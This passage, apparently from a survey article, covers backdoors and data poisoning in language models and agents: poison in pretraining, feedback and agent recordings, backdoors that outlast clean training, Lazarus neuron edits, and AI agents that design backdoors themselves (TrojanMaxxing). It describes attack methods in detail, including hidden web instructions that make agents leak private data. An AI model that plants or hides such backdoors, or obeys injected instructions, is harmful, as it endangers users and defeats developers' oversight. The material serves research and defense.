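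To remove the backdoors, the researchers used higher learning rates than is normal for models of this size, and the models lost a fair amount of ability on other tests. But three sleeper agents built by other people lost their backdoors to ordinary fine-tuning with little damage. The researchers do not say that *Sleeper Agents* was wrong, but they think pirate training would have worked on its models too, and that making a backdoor robust is harder than the paper suggests.

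### Poison planted in pretraining

In October 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested poison that enters with the web text at the start of training, which Hubinger's team had not done. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. The poison made up 0.1% of the tokens and consisted of invented chats between a user and an assistant. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of helpful and safe answers, and applied direct preference optimization using the same datasets.

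The most persistent backdoor made models produce gibberish. After both stages, it worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and without the trigger the models wrote as coherently as clean ones. It still worked when poison made up 0.001% of the tokens. The backdoor that made a model repeat its confidential instructions also lasted. In models with more than a billion parameters, it extracted more text than a hand-written request did from clean models.

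The jailbreak backdoor did not survive in a form useful to an attacker. Adding the trigger to a harmful request did not consistently produce more unsafe answers than a clean model gave, though it often made the models respond with repetitive nonsense. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their briefly trained models may have been too weak to learn to give coherent harmful answers.

The content of the safety training may also have mattered, because it included harmful requests paired with safe answers. These requests resembled the attacker's prompts but lacked the trigger, and a base model that has not yet learned to refuse gets many of them wrong. Training on them would therefore have changed the shared weights substantially, in a direction that weakens the backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* reports an experiment that fits this inference. The researchers planted a similar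 backdoor during supervised fine-tuning, then ran clean preference training on harmlessness data. Afterwards, the model responded to triggered and untriggered requests in the same way.

The remaining attack had no trigger. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, such as which of two rivers is longer, and wrote poisoned data that always favored one side, which for the facts was the wrong one. After post-training, the models still leaned toward the attacker's choices more than clean models did. The researchers count any measurable difference from a clean model as "persistent", but an advertiser or propagandist would probably want a larger effect.

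### A backdoor in a command-line agent

Hu and colleagues ran a harder test in October 2026, because their payload was an action the finished agent had to take. They pretrained three models from scratch with the design of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. They then post-trained the models on clean data to make them agents that answer requests with terminal commands. The post-training consisted of five passes through about 144,000 fine-tuning examples, preference training on 9,369 pairs of answers about safety, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

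The researchers then gave each agent about 1,000 triggered prompts, repeating each prompt 32 times. Their headline figures count a prompt as a success if any of the 32 attempts succeeded, but an appendix gives the much lower rate for single attempts. The table shows averages over three training runs for poison that states the rule in ordinary documents.

| Parameters | Company name in a file path, any of 32 attempts | Company name in a file path, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
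|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Even the strongest backdoor worked only about half the time on a given attempt, though that is still alarming for an agent with access to someone's files. The rare string is a much weaker threat at this scale. Results also varied between runs that differed only in random seed. For the middle model and the company name, the any-of-32 rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

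Repeated attempts helped the attacker less than the single-attempt rates suggest. If every attempt had an independent 1.8% chance of success, 32 attempts would succeed at least once on about 44% of prompts, but the measured figure was 10.5%. Some of this gap comes from averaging runs with different success rates, but successes must also have clustered on certain prompts. If the trigger lands in a request where the attack rarely works, the attacker may get nothing however often the agent retries.

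In the largest model, with the company name as the trigger, this backdoor fired more often after clean training. The any-of-32 rate rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, then stayed almost level at 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues explain that the base model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and gives commands, and that the backdoor became visible once clean fine-tuning taught it that format. A developer who tested only the base model could have badly underestimated the danger.

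The wording of the poisoned documents mattered even more than the trigger. When the documents demonstrated the behavior in invented chats instead of stating it as a rule, the largest model's rate of showing the behavior at least once in 32 attempts fell from 92.7% to 3.2% with the company name and from 10.5% to 0.0% with the rare string. The rate on single attempts with the company name fell from 50.9% to 0.1%.

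The researchers' conjecture about beliefs and habits agrees with the mechanism above. Clean chats resemble invented chats much more than they resemble a change log, so they should interfere more with what the model learned from the invented chats. But the demonstrations were already almost useless right after fine-tuning, and tests of the base model are a poor guide to what it had learned. The experiment therefore can't show whether clean training erased the habit or the model never learned it well. Invented chats can leave lasting effects, since Zhang and colleagues used them to plant the gibberish backdoor, but gibberish is a far simpler payload than a working command in the right place.

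At lower doses, almost nothing was left to measure. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the largest agent's any-of-32 rate of 1.4% came from about 22 successes in 32,000 attempts (0.07%). The agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so a trace of the backdoor did survive. But 50,000 documents gave a lower any-of-32 rate, 0.8%, and each dose had only one training run, so these results don't establish how the backdoor's strength depends on the dose.

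### Planted behavior that fades

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, models lost most of a planted preference after fine-tuning on clean chat and safety data. The researchers had pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on poisoned data. The poison made the models prefer one company to a rival in three pairs, such as Boeing over Airbus, and needed no trigger. The researchers tested whether a model gave a higher probability to an answer favoring the attacker's company than to the same answer with the names swapped.

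With 0.1% poison, the preference was about equally strong in base models of every size, at 18 to 21 percentage points above a clean model. After fine-tuning, it was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. Extra poison no longer strengthened the preference much, since a hundred times as much raised it only from 2.3 points to 2.6 in the largest model. The least conspicuous version of the poison, which had no labels marking questions and answers, left no preference. The researchers used only 20 held-out comparisons for each pair of companies, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

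Behavior that depends on a trigger can fade too. When Souly and colleagues continued to pretrain their poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the backdoor that made the models switch to German slowly weakened. It had worked almost every time in each model at the start, but how fast it faded depended on how the poison had been mixed into the training batches. A high success rate just after poisoning is therefore a poor predictor of how long a backdoor will last.

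In one of these tests, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much clean text as the one before. The lighthouse intercept falls in a similar way, though this may be a coincidence. Clean text also made the backdoor more precise. At first, strings that resembled the trigger sometimes switched the model to German, but this soon stopped. As with adversarial training, this would have made the backdoor harder for a tester to find by accident.

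Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor much more. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on all the poisoned examples first and then on 100,000 harmless ones, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero, however many poisoned examples they had used. As a stand-in for safety training, they used 2,000 German questions with English answers, which nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought the success rate below 30%. These examples did not contain the trigger, but they penalized the payload by teaching the model not to answer in German.

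### Whether the trigger explains the difference

The mechanism implies that a trigger should protect planted behavior, and two of these experiments seem consistent with this. Hu and colleagues' triggered command survived post-training and worked better in larger models, while the untriggered preference for a company faded, especially in larger models. But the two experiments also used different payloads, fine-tuning data and measures of success, so comparing them cannot isolate the trigger's effect.

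Zhang and colleagues' results are evidence against the idea that a trigger fully explains whether planted behavior survives. In similar models given the same post-training, the jailbreak, which had a trigger, did not measurably survive, but the biased comparisons, which had none, did. Souly and colleagues' Llama backdoor disappeared after training on clean data that contained neither the trigger nor any harmful requests.

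If absence from clean data were the main protection, the rare string should have lasted at least as well as a company's name in a file path, but in Hu and colleagues' own figures it did far worse. The test prompts may partly explain this. Those with the company name asked for help with setting something up, where downloading and running a script is natural. Those with the rare string asked for unrelated tasks, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloading or installing software.

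Calling the preference for Boeing untriggered is also a little misleading, because it shows only when someone compares Boeing with Airbus, which happens in few conversations in a general fine-tuning set. The clean data contained no triggers and probably almost nothing that directly contradicted the preference. If so, the preference faded mainly because fine-tuning changed weights it shared with other behavior.

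The most plausible inference is that a trigger helps planted behavior survive by shielding it from direct correction, but does not guarantee survival. Survival also seems to depend on how firmly the model learned the behavior and on whether the clean data resemble the attacker's prompts or penalize the payload. This would explain why jailbreaks survive poorly, since safety training targets the output they are meant to produce, and why a harmful terminal command can survive training that doesn't cover such commands.

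A direct test would be fairly simple, but none of the experiments described here ran one. Researchers could plant the same preference for a company in two copies of a model, making the preference depend on a rare string in only one copy. They would need to check that both copies had learned the preference equally well before giving them the same clean fine-tuning.

### Removing a backdoor on purpose

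Developers who know a backdoor's trigger can target the backdoor directly by putting the trigger into ordinary prompts and training the model to answer normally, which is the quick route in the lighthouse example. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) describes a way to remove a backdoor without further training. The method compares a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, with and without the trigger. The average difference gives a direction associated with the backdoor, and the weights are then edited so that the layers can no longer change the activations in that direction.

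Simply deleting this direction made a model more willing to comply with harmful requests, because it overlapped with the directions the model uses to refuse them. The researchers therefore hold four refusal directions fixed during the edit. Their method had the lowest average attack success rate of the defenses they compared, including 0% for backdoors that inserted malicious code. The overlap is further evidence that backdoors share weights with ordinary behavior, so removing a backdoor carelessly can make a model less safe.

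The method works only if the developer knows the trigger, and a developer who knows it has already solved much of the problem. Defenses that don't require the trigger give inconsistent results across models and attacks, according to Kim and colleagues. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tests an odd but promising defense of this kind. The developer plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and a harmless payload, hoping to displace the unknown one, and then trains the model to forget the second backdoor.

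In 115 experiments on agents, planting the harmless backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the forgetting step removed almost all of the rest. When up to four backdoors were planted together, fine-tuning erased only about 36% of them, but removing one known backdoor from each group also removed 52 of the 60 others. A developer who did not know the triggers for the remaining eight would have had no simple way to tell that they had survived.

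## Poisoned feedback, instructions and agent recordings used after pretraining

Post-training can weaken a backdoor if the data is clean, but it also gives attackers another chance to plant one. The datasets are small enough for a few hundred poisoned examples to matter, and few later training stages remain to dilute them. But developers guard this data more closely than web text, so the attacker's main problem is getting access to it.

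### Who can reach the data

Much of the data comes from contractors. Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers, says about 30,000 people work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). On one project, several hundred people wrote sample questions, ideal answers and criteria for grading them. Nobody told the worker in the story whose model she was training, which would make it hard for a malicious worker to target a particular developer.

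Users supply prompts and ratings. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported, based on leaked documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models.

Website owners can also influence this data. Developers often train an agent on recordings of a stronger agent doing tasks, and those tasks may include browsing the web. Whatever a page makes the stronger agent do can end up in the recording.

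### How a flipped comparison changes a model

Suppose an annotator prefers answer y₊ to answer y₋ for a prompt x. In the classic method of preference training, the reward model learns its scores r by minimizing

−log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)).

Flipping the comparison swaps y₊ and y₋, so training raises the score of the worse answer. The assistant later writes its own answers during reinforcement learning, so the flip affects it only if it distorts the scores enough and the assistant sometimes writes the kind of answer that the distorted scores favor.

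Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no reward model. Its loss is

L = −log σ(m), where m = β[log(π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x))].

Here π is the probability that the assistant gives a particular answer, π₀ is that probability before this training began, and β sets how closely the assistant stays to its starting point. The margin m measures how far training has moved the assistant toward the preferred answer. A flip reverses the sign of m, so training directly makes the worse answer more likely.

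An honest label raises the margin m with strength σ(−m), while a flipped label lowers it with strength σ(m). At the start, m is 0 and both strengths are 0.5. Once honest data has raised m to 3, the strength is about 0.05 for an honest label and 0.95 for a flipped one, so one flipped label offsets about 20 honest labels on that comparison.

The two strengths always add up to 1. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that flipping a label in a simplified form of DPO therefore changes the gradient by a fixed amount at any stage of training. This makes it easier to work out in advance which labels to flip.

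### A backdoor planted through human feedback

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulates an annotator who writes harmful requests, adds a secret word to each, and marks the more harmful answer as better. The experiments used Llama 2 models and a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons.

Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, about 210, was enough to corrupt the reward model. With the trigger present, the share of test pairs in which it scored the safer answer higher fell from about 75% to 44%. The assistant was much harder to corrupt, acquiring the backdoor only when about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, were poisoned. The researchers thought poisoning that many might be impractical for a real attacker.

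A poisoning rate of 3% was enough if the attacker poisoned only requests about murder, though that backdoor worked poorly on other subjects. It was also enough if the developer made two passes over the data during reinforcement learning. The attack assumed that developers reuse the annotators' prompts in this stage and don't check for malicious labels.

The backdoor worked even on kinds of harmful requests that the poisoned data didn't cover. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data didn't produce this effect.

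### Choosing which comparisons to flip

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues tried a similar backdoor on DPO with the same dataset in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024, revised June 2025). They report that poisoning 0.5% of the data can be enough, but only if the attacker chooses the comparisons well. To choose them, the researchers first trained a model on all the clean data, then flipped the comparisons with the largest margins.

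GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned models' answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, a Llama 2 model averaged 3.42 when 0.5% of the comparisons were flipped in this way. When comparisons were flipped at random, it averaged 2.26 at 0.5% and 3.43 at 4%. An attacker who flips comparisons at random therefore needs about as much poisoned data for DPO as for the classic method.

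Flips have a stronger effect at large margins, which helps to explain why selecting the comparisons to poison works. But the reward model's loss has the same form, and Rando and Tramèr gained little by poisoning the most clear-cut comparisons. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that the classic method's two stages protect it. An ordinary annotator could hardly use their selection method, because it requires the full dataset and a trial training run. The best comparisons to poison also differed between models, with almost no overlap between Llama 2's and those of the other two models tested.

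The choice of which examples to poison also matters in supervised fine-tuning. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept the number of poisoned examples fixed and changed only which ones they poisoned. The attack success rate, scored on one response per prompt, ranged from 3% to 80%. Experiments that poison randomly chosen examples can therefore badly underestimate a skilled attacker, though the method for finding the strongest sets takes a few hundred trial fine-tuning runs.

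### Votes from ordinary users

Users can choose a prompt and vote on the answer, but the model writes the answer. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) got false answers to upvote by telling a model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one. In simulations, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them malicious. They mostly used KTO, a method that learns from votes on single answers instead of comparisons between two answers.

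On multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the model chose the false answer 65% of the time, up from 5%. But when the researchers asked open questions, it went back to its earlier answers. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were malicious, only 16% of its open answers contained the false claim. Under DPO, the original 200 malicious ratings produced the false claim in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones. The researchers call this effect comparable to the one under KTO, but it is far weaker.

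Mixing malicious ratings with many ordinary ones gave little protection in the multiple-choice tests. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without the malicious ratings. One person could submit 100 ratings in an afternoon. A developer could limit how many ratings from one account enter training, and a long run of prompts asking for random choices would be easy to notice.

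### Rewards that reinforce the wrong behavior

An attacker can poison the tasks used in reinforcement learning even when an automatic checker replaces the human judge. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) combined mathematics, science or programming problems with harmful requests. They wrote the instructions so that a model that refused the request would also leave the problem unsolved. The checker graded only the problem, so a model that refused received no reward, while one that complied could receive the full reward.

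After training on about 200 of these tasks mixed with 8,000 to 13,000 clean ones, the five models tested gave harmful answers at average rates of 60% to 76% when the trigger was present, up from 9% to 25% before training. In a comparison of methods, about 50 examples had a similar effect through supervised fine-tuning. Models were hardest to poison through human feedback, which agrees with Rando and Tramèr's result.

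The trigger is a long set of instructions, which makes it easier to detect. It also works partly as an ordinary jailbreak. On one benchmark, it raised the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 18% in an unpoisoned model, and to 59% in the poisoned one. An existing jailbreak method reached 76% without poisoning.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor even when all its tasks are clean. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on examples in which the assistant forwards the user's question to an attacker's server. After fine-tuning, both models did this at most 0.2% of the time. But the server returned correct answers, so the few responses that used it earned higher rewards during reinforcement learning. By the end, both models contacted the server on nearly every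 training question, and on about 20% and 13% of unfamiliar ones.

Reinforcement learning had little effect on the credential-stealing backdoor in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, probably because stealing credentials doesn't help an agent solve programming tasks. Contacting the server did help, so training reinforced it. However, this attack required internet access during training and a server that held the answers to every training question. The server had those answers because the questions came from public datasets. When Lai and colleagues planted a weaker tendency to contact the server, reinforcement learning didn't amplify it.

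### Poison aimed at one task

An attacker who wants to influence how a model does one kind of task may not need a secret trigger. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on 1,000 clean examples of various tasks and 10 poisoned ones. In the main test, the poisoned examples taught the models to include a chosen year, animal, place or name in any poem they wrote.

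The researchers tried 16 versions of the poison on each model. On average, the planted content appeared in 38.8% of poems, with one poem scored at a time. With the most effective version for each model, the rate exceeded 70% on 11 of the 12 models. The planted content appeared in only about 0.5% of answers to other tasks, and scores on standard tests barely changed. Mentioning the planted word five times in each example roughly doubled the success rate compared with mentioning it once. Average success fell from 34% for 100-word outputs to 12% for 1,000-word outputs.

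These results probably overstate what 10 examples could do in a typical dataset. The clean data contained no examples of the poisoned task, so every poem the models trained on was poisoned. Adding thousands of ordinary poems to the fine-tuning data would presumably weaken the planted behavior. The danger is greater for unusual tasks, where one supplier may provide all the examples.

### Recordings of agents at work

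*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways to plant a backdoor that makes an agent send a user's private information to an attacker. The attacker can supply poisoned recordings, release a doctored base model, or tamper with the websites and tools that a stronger "teacher" agent uses while the developer records it.

For the first method, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 recordings of an agent using a shop's customer-service tools. The attack never worked with 40 poisoned recordings. It worked on 1% of test tasks with 80 and on 97% with 100, counting one attempt per task in each of three trials. For web browsing, the training set had about 45,000 recorded steps. The fewest poisoned steps that had any effect were 225, and 454 gave a success rate of 99%.

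These thresholds depend on the trigger. When 5% of the web data was poisoned, a trigger made of ordinary words succeeded on 98% of tasks, while a random-looking string of similar length succeeded on only 8%. Hu and colleagues likewise found that a company's name worked far better as a trigger than a rare string.

An attacker who tampers with a website or tool needs no access to the dataset. The researchers hid instructions in a web page or a tool's output, telling the teacher to leak information. When the teacher obeyed, its action went into the recordings and the student agent learned to copy it. The same hidden instructions then served as the trigger in the finished agent. Before the student's training, they already worked as a prompt injection on 17% of tool tasks and 41% of web tasks. After training, they worked on 100% and 92%. The student also completed more of its ordinary tasks, so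 a developer who checked only its performance on those would have seen an improvement.

Most safeguards failed. When the attacker supplied the recordings, none of the four screening models caught more than 8% of the poisoned data, and the one that caught the most also flagged half of the clean tool recordings. When the attacker hid instructions in web pages, a program called AprielGuard caught 69% of the poisoned data with no false alarms, which would have left about 380 of 1,242 poisoned steps. Boisvert and colleagues argue that this is still enough for the attack to work, because 225 had some effect in the first method, but they didn't train an agent on the filtered data. GPT-5 mini, which checked the finished agents' actions, caught every malicious web action without a false alarm but none of the malicious tool actions.

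### Whether access is rare and traceable

Skeptics such as He and colleagues reply that strangers can't easily access supervised data, and that developers can trace the people who can. The numbers support them for preference data. If 300 annotators contributed equally to a dataset, each would supply 0.33% of it, and reaching Rando and Tramèr's 5% would take 15 conspirators. A developer can make the attack harder by having different people write the prompts and compare the answers. An annotator who can't add a trigger can then only flip labels, and Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip about 25% of the comparisons for that to work, even when they chose them carefully.

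Supervised examples are more exposed, because about 100 poisoned ones can be enough, and Souly and colleagues found that the number needed barely grows with the size of the dataset. One contractor could write that many. But each example on the Mercor project took several hours, so writing 100 would take a couple of months, and other workers would review them.

The contractor would also leave a trail, because Mercor's recruits sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that contractors do get caught breaking rules. But checking for AI-written answers is different from checking for poison. A record of who wrote each example deters an attacker only if someone is likely to discover the poison, and well-made poison leaves the model's ordinary performance intact.

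The skeptics' reply is weakest when the attack comes through a website. Anyone can publish a page with hidden instructions, and a developer who traces a bad recording to that page may find only a false name. The attacker still needs the developer's agents to visit the page and obey it hundreds of times, in recordings that pass any quality checks. One obscure site is unlikely to produce that many recordings, but a popular site or a widely used tool might.

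## Backdoors in open-weight models and the models built on them

An attacker who publishes a doctored model does not need access to anyone's dataset, because victims download the finished weights. Some victims then build on the model and publish the results. Zeng, Severi and colleagues point out in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) that people who host their own agents often run a fine-tuned, merged or compressed copy of a model from a public site such as Hugging Face, not the original release. The maker of such a copy may unknowingly pass on a backdoor that someone else planted in the original.

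### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, W, and ends at W + ΔW, where ΔW is the sum of many small steps. Suppose a typical weight has a size of about 0.02 and each of 1,000 steps moves it by 0.00001. If every step went in the same direction, the weight would move by 0.01, half its size. If the directions were random, the steps would mostly cancel and the weight would move by only about 0.0003. Training pushes a weight steadily in one direction only when the user's data consistently favor that direction. As in the lighthouse example, clean data without the trigger give little steady push to the weights that recognize the trigger.

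Researchers saw this danger before chatbots became popular. In 2020 Keita Kurita, Paul Michel and Graham Neubig poisoned the weights of BERT, a language model that people fine-tuned for tasks such as spotting toxic comments. A victim who fine-tuned the poisoned copy on clean data got a classifier that a rare word could flip. To keep the victim's training from undoing the backdoor, the attackers' own training included the term

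λ max(0, −g₁ · g₂),

where g₁ and g₂ are again the gradients of the backdoor's loss and the clean loss, and λ sets how much the term counts. It penalizes weights from which a clean training step would weaken the backdoor.

Kurita's attack required knowing roughly what the victim would use the model for. BadPre, published in 2021, removed this requirement by poisoning the pretraining. Its trigger words scrambled BERT's internal representation of a sentence, so classifiers built on it for quite different tasks failed when the words appeared. But the attacker could no longer choose which wrong answer the classifier gave.

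The experiments on persistence are also the best measurements of inheritance for today's models, because clean training has the same effect on a backdoor no matter who runs it. The results vary. Clean training greatly weakened the credential-stealing backdoors in coding agents, strengthened the one in Hu and colleagues' largest model, and erased some of the backdoors in the Llama models. A hobbyist who fine-tunes on a few thousand examples trains much less than a developer does in post-training, so more of a backdoor should remain.

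### Adapters, merges and students

Many people can't afford to retrain every weight, so they train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen base model. In the most common design, the change to a weight matrix is ΔW = BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, or 16.8 million weights, an adapter of rank 16 has 131,072 weights, about 0.8% as many. Training the adapter leaves the base weights as the attacker published them. The adapter can suppress a backdoor in those weights, but the backdoor returns if the user removes the adapter or swaps in another.

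Merging averages the weights of several models, usually ones fine-tuned from the same base. If the base was tampered with, every model in the merge has the same alteration and averaging preserves it. If only one of two models was tampered with, averaging them equally halves the alteration.

Distillation trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, and copies no weights. If none of the prompts contains the trigger, the teacher never shows the payload and the student has no examples of it to learn from. Distillation should therefore remove most backdoors with a rare trigger. It gives less protection against an opinion that affects everything the teacher writes, as Draganov and colleagues showed with their sentiment poison. A student that starts from the same tampered base model as its teacher inherits the backdoor whatever the teacher's outputs contain.

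Attackers can also use distillation. *Kerkoporta* (2026) recorded a 122-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family doing coding work and used the recordings to help backdoor two smaller models from the same family. The attack used supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The paper tested it in three programs that run coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex.

### Rewriting dormant neurons

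Someone who holds the weights can also skip the poisoned data and change the numbers directly. Zeng and colleagues, all of them at Microsoft, call their version of this attack Lazarus. It alters the last of the model's feed-forward layers, which contains thousands of units called neurons. Each neuron receives a vector h that represents the text so far and adds

silu(g · h)(u · h)d

to the vector from which the model predicts its next token. Here g, u and d are the neuron's own weights, and silu(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). When z is 10, silu(z) is almost exactly 10, but when z is −10 it is about −0.0005. The weights g therefore act as a gate that decides when the neuron has any effect, and d determines which tokens it makes more likely.

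Some neurons are dormant, meaning that switching them off barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. Lazarus rewrites a few of these. The first activates only when the trigger is present, and pushes the model toward the first token of the payload. The second activates only once that token follows the trigger, and pushes the model toward the next token, and so on. The number of neurons limits the length of the payload, but a short command can download a program of any length.

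In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an agent model from the chipmaker Nvidia, the researchers rewrote seven of more than 12,000 neurons in the layer. They used 23 examples, seven of them with the trigger, and the model then produced the full payload in 98.8% of triggered test contexts. For Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, the rate was 51.0% with 23 examples and 83.7% with about 2,400. The payload never appeared in contexts without the trigger. These figures count one prediction per recorded context, with the correct earlier tokens supplied, so they don't measure how often an agent running freely would carry out the command.

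TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a live demonstration in which an agent with ten altered neurons spent three turns repairing a server as asked. When the server returned a "connection refused" error, the backdoor was triggered and the agent issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script.

Ordinary tests would probably not have exposed the edit. The original Qwen model completed 41 of 88 tasks on Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a command line, and two edited versions each completed 37. Each task was attempted only once, so the gap of four could be due to chance, and a user without the original's score would have nothing to compare. However, the payload must match the format in which a particular agent gives commands. A single edit trained to cover many formats succeeded in 26% and 75% of contexts for two agents whose formats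 were included in the training, and in 40% for a third whose format was not.

Judging by the formula, such a backdoor would probably be hard to remove by accident. Fine-tuning on clean text hardly changes the neuron's weights, because the gate stays shut and their gradients are close to zero. However, fine-tuning also changes earlier layers and therefore h, which could stop the trigger from opening the gate. Merging should do more damage. An equal merge with a clean model roughly halves g, u and d, and the neuron's effect depends on the product of all three, so it falls to about an eighth. An attacker could offset this loss by making the weights larger. These are predictions from the formula, not measurements.

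### Two Microsoft studies in one week

Microsoft announced Lazarus on November 10 in *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026). Two days later, it published *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can hijack coding agents after pretraining and let an attacker run code on the victim's machine.

Lazarus and *Trained to betray* appear to be separate studies. Blake Bullwinkel and Giorgio Severi worked on both, but the other named contributors and the method of attack differ. Lazarus changes a handful of neurons in a finished model and needs no poisoned training set. *Trained to betray* concerns the materials that developers use in post-training. Boisvert and colleagues similarly treated poisoned recordings and backdoored base models as two ways into the same supply chain.

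Unlike that of most attacks, the central idea of Lazarus reportedly came from an AI model. Zeng and colleagues say that Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5, discovered it on its own in February 2026, after Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, asked it to look for a way to backdoor a model without retraining it. The researchers told security teams at Microsoft and elsewhere about the attack, then spent months formalizing it and working on defenses before publishing.

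### TrojanMaxxing

In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) left nearly all of the work to AI agents. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 the weights of vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and asked for a backdoor that an almost invisible change to an image would activate. The agents had to design both the trigger and the edit to the weights. They could run the target model and inspect its weights, but the instructions banned gradients, training and automated search. They also had no internet access, so they couldn't look up published attacks.

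Three of the five targets, LlavaGuard, QwenGuard and ShieldGemma 2, screen images for unsafe content. The other two, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, read text in images. The trigger could change each pixel's brightness by at most 4 of the 256 levels in an ordinary image. It made the edited screening models label as safe 93% to 100% of the images they would otherwise have flagged, with one response per image. It made the reading models produce the attacker's chosen text in 78% to 100% of answers. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by no more than two percentage points.

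The edits changed between 0.0003% and 0.023% of a model's weights. Successful runs on the screening models took one to two and a half hours, and every run cost less than $30 in agent fees. That excludes the cost of the computer that ran the target model, but a few thousand trial runs of a small model are also cheap.

The agents usually built a chain of edits. One part of the model detected the trigger, otherwise quiet neurons carried the signal onward, and a set of neurons near the beginning or end of the language model then made it produce the answer token by token. Like Lazarus, the agents favored neurons that did little on ordinary inputs. On ShieldGemma 2, Opus changed the final layer to favor "safe". Mythos altered the part that processes images, so that a picture with the trigger looked like a blank gray one to the rest of the model. The model therefore labeled it harmless, as it should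 for a picture that really is blank.

The attack was least effective on shop receipts. Qwen2-VL gave the attacker's text for every receipt less than 1.5 times as tall as it was wide, but for only 55% of those between two and three times as tall as they were wide. When the attack failed, the model gave a garbled version of the attacker's text instead of the right answer.

Anthropic's safety filters stopped one run, in which Mythos was editing LlavaGuard, and no other run triggered them. The researchers had described the job to the agents as harmless weight editing. Using agents reduces the skill an attacker needs more than it reduces the cost, because poisoned fine-tuning of a small model was already cheap. The five targets had at most 4.3 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent could do the same to a model a hundred times larger.

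Direct edits also remove a clue that defenders use. The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) relies partly on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize their poisoned training data, and a model edited by hand has no such data to memorize.

### What compression does to a backdoor

Users with small computers often quantize a model, storing each weight with fewer bits. Dabholkar and colleagues compressed their edited models from 16 or 32 bits per weight to 8 and 4, and tested each one on 50 images. In the table, "backdoor" is the attack success rate with one response per image, and "agreement" is the share of clean images on which the edited model gave the same answer as an unedited model compressed the same way.

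| Model | Edited by | At 4 bits | At 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | Opus 5.5 | Backdoor 100%, agreement at least 98% | Backdoor 100%, agreement 98% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Mythos 5.2 | Every image rated safe, agreement 62% | Backdoor 3%, agreement 89% |
| QwenGuard | Opus 5.5 | Backdoor 0%, agreement 98% | Malformed answers, agreement 0% |
| QwenGuard | Mythos 5.2 | Malformed answers, agreement 0% | Malformed answers, agreement 5% |
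| PaliGemma | Opus 5.5 | Backdoor 96%, agreement 74% | Backdoor 0%, agreement 39% |
| Qwen2-VL | Opus 5.5 | Backdoor 0%, agreement 78% | Backdoor 0%, agreement 2% |

Opus's QwenGuard lost its backdoor when compressed to 4 bits and otherwise worked almost perfectly, and Mythos's ShieldGemma came close to this at 8 bits. The researchers' conclusion that compression either leaves the backdoor intact or ruins the model is therefore a little too strong. But no user could have predicted which outcome they would get.

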